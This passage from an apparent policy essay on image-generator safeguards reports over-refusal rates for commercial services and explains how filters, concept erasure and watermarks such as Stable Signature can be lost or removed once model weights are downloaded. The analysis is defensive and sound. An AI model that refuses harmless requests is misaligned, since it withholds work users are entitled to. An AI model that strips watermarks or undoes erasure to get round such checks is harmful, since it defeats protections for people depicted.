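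The ban on all sexualized depiction would also prohibit Otto Mühl's sexual collage of public figures, although the European Court of Human Rights protected its exhibition. The filter would refuse some harmless requests as well. In Cheng and colleagues' test, the four commercial services refused between 34% and 68% of harmless prompts in the sexual category, though these prompts were likely to confuse a filter.

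A general-purpose service can still reasonably accept this drawback. Few satirists need an image generator to make sexual pictures of people who haven't consented, and those who do can use other tools. A legal ban would need more exceptions than one company's policy.

Instead of refusing a request for realistic political satire, the service could offer an alternative, such as a drawn version or a label inside the picture. It should ask the user first, because a joke changed without the user's knowledge might easily lose its point. When Cheng and colleagues had an AI model rewrite harmless prompts to avoid refusals, only 44% of the prompts about illegal activities and 66% of those about sexual content kept their original meaning.

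### When anyone can download the model

Most of these safeguards are part of the hosted service, not the model. Yang and colleagues compared Alibaba's hosted image editor with the open-weight model behind it. The hosted version blocked 6.8% of requests, while the copy on the researchers' own computers blocked none of the 5,940. The three open-weight models that Hoag and colleagues tested didn't refuse any requests either. Someone who runs a model at home can leave out name filters, opt-out lists and checks on finished images.

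Changes to the training data remain effective after a user downloads the model, because the user can't recover what the model never learned, although they can add a face or sexual material with an add-on. Concept erasure also remains effective at first, but Suriyakumar and colleagues found that later training can undo it even when nobody intends to. A developer that relies on erasure should therefore retest the model after the kinds of training that users commonly do.

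A watermark survives only if the developer builds it into the model. One method, Stable Signature, adjusts the part that turns the model's output into pixels, so that every picture carries the mark. But a user with full control of the model can replace or retrain that part, and can also leave out signed metadata or a visible label.

Removal after notice works just as well for pictures from open-weight models. Platforms can also label pictures they learn are fake. Neither measure helps if the user shares the picture only in private messages, and the harm to the singer may begin before anyone shares the picture.
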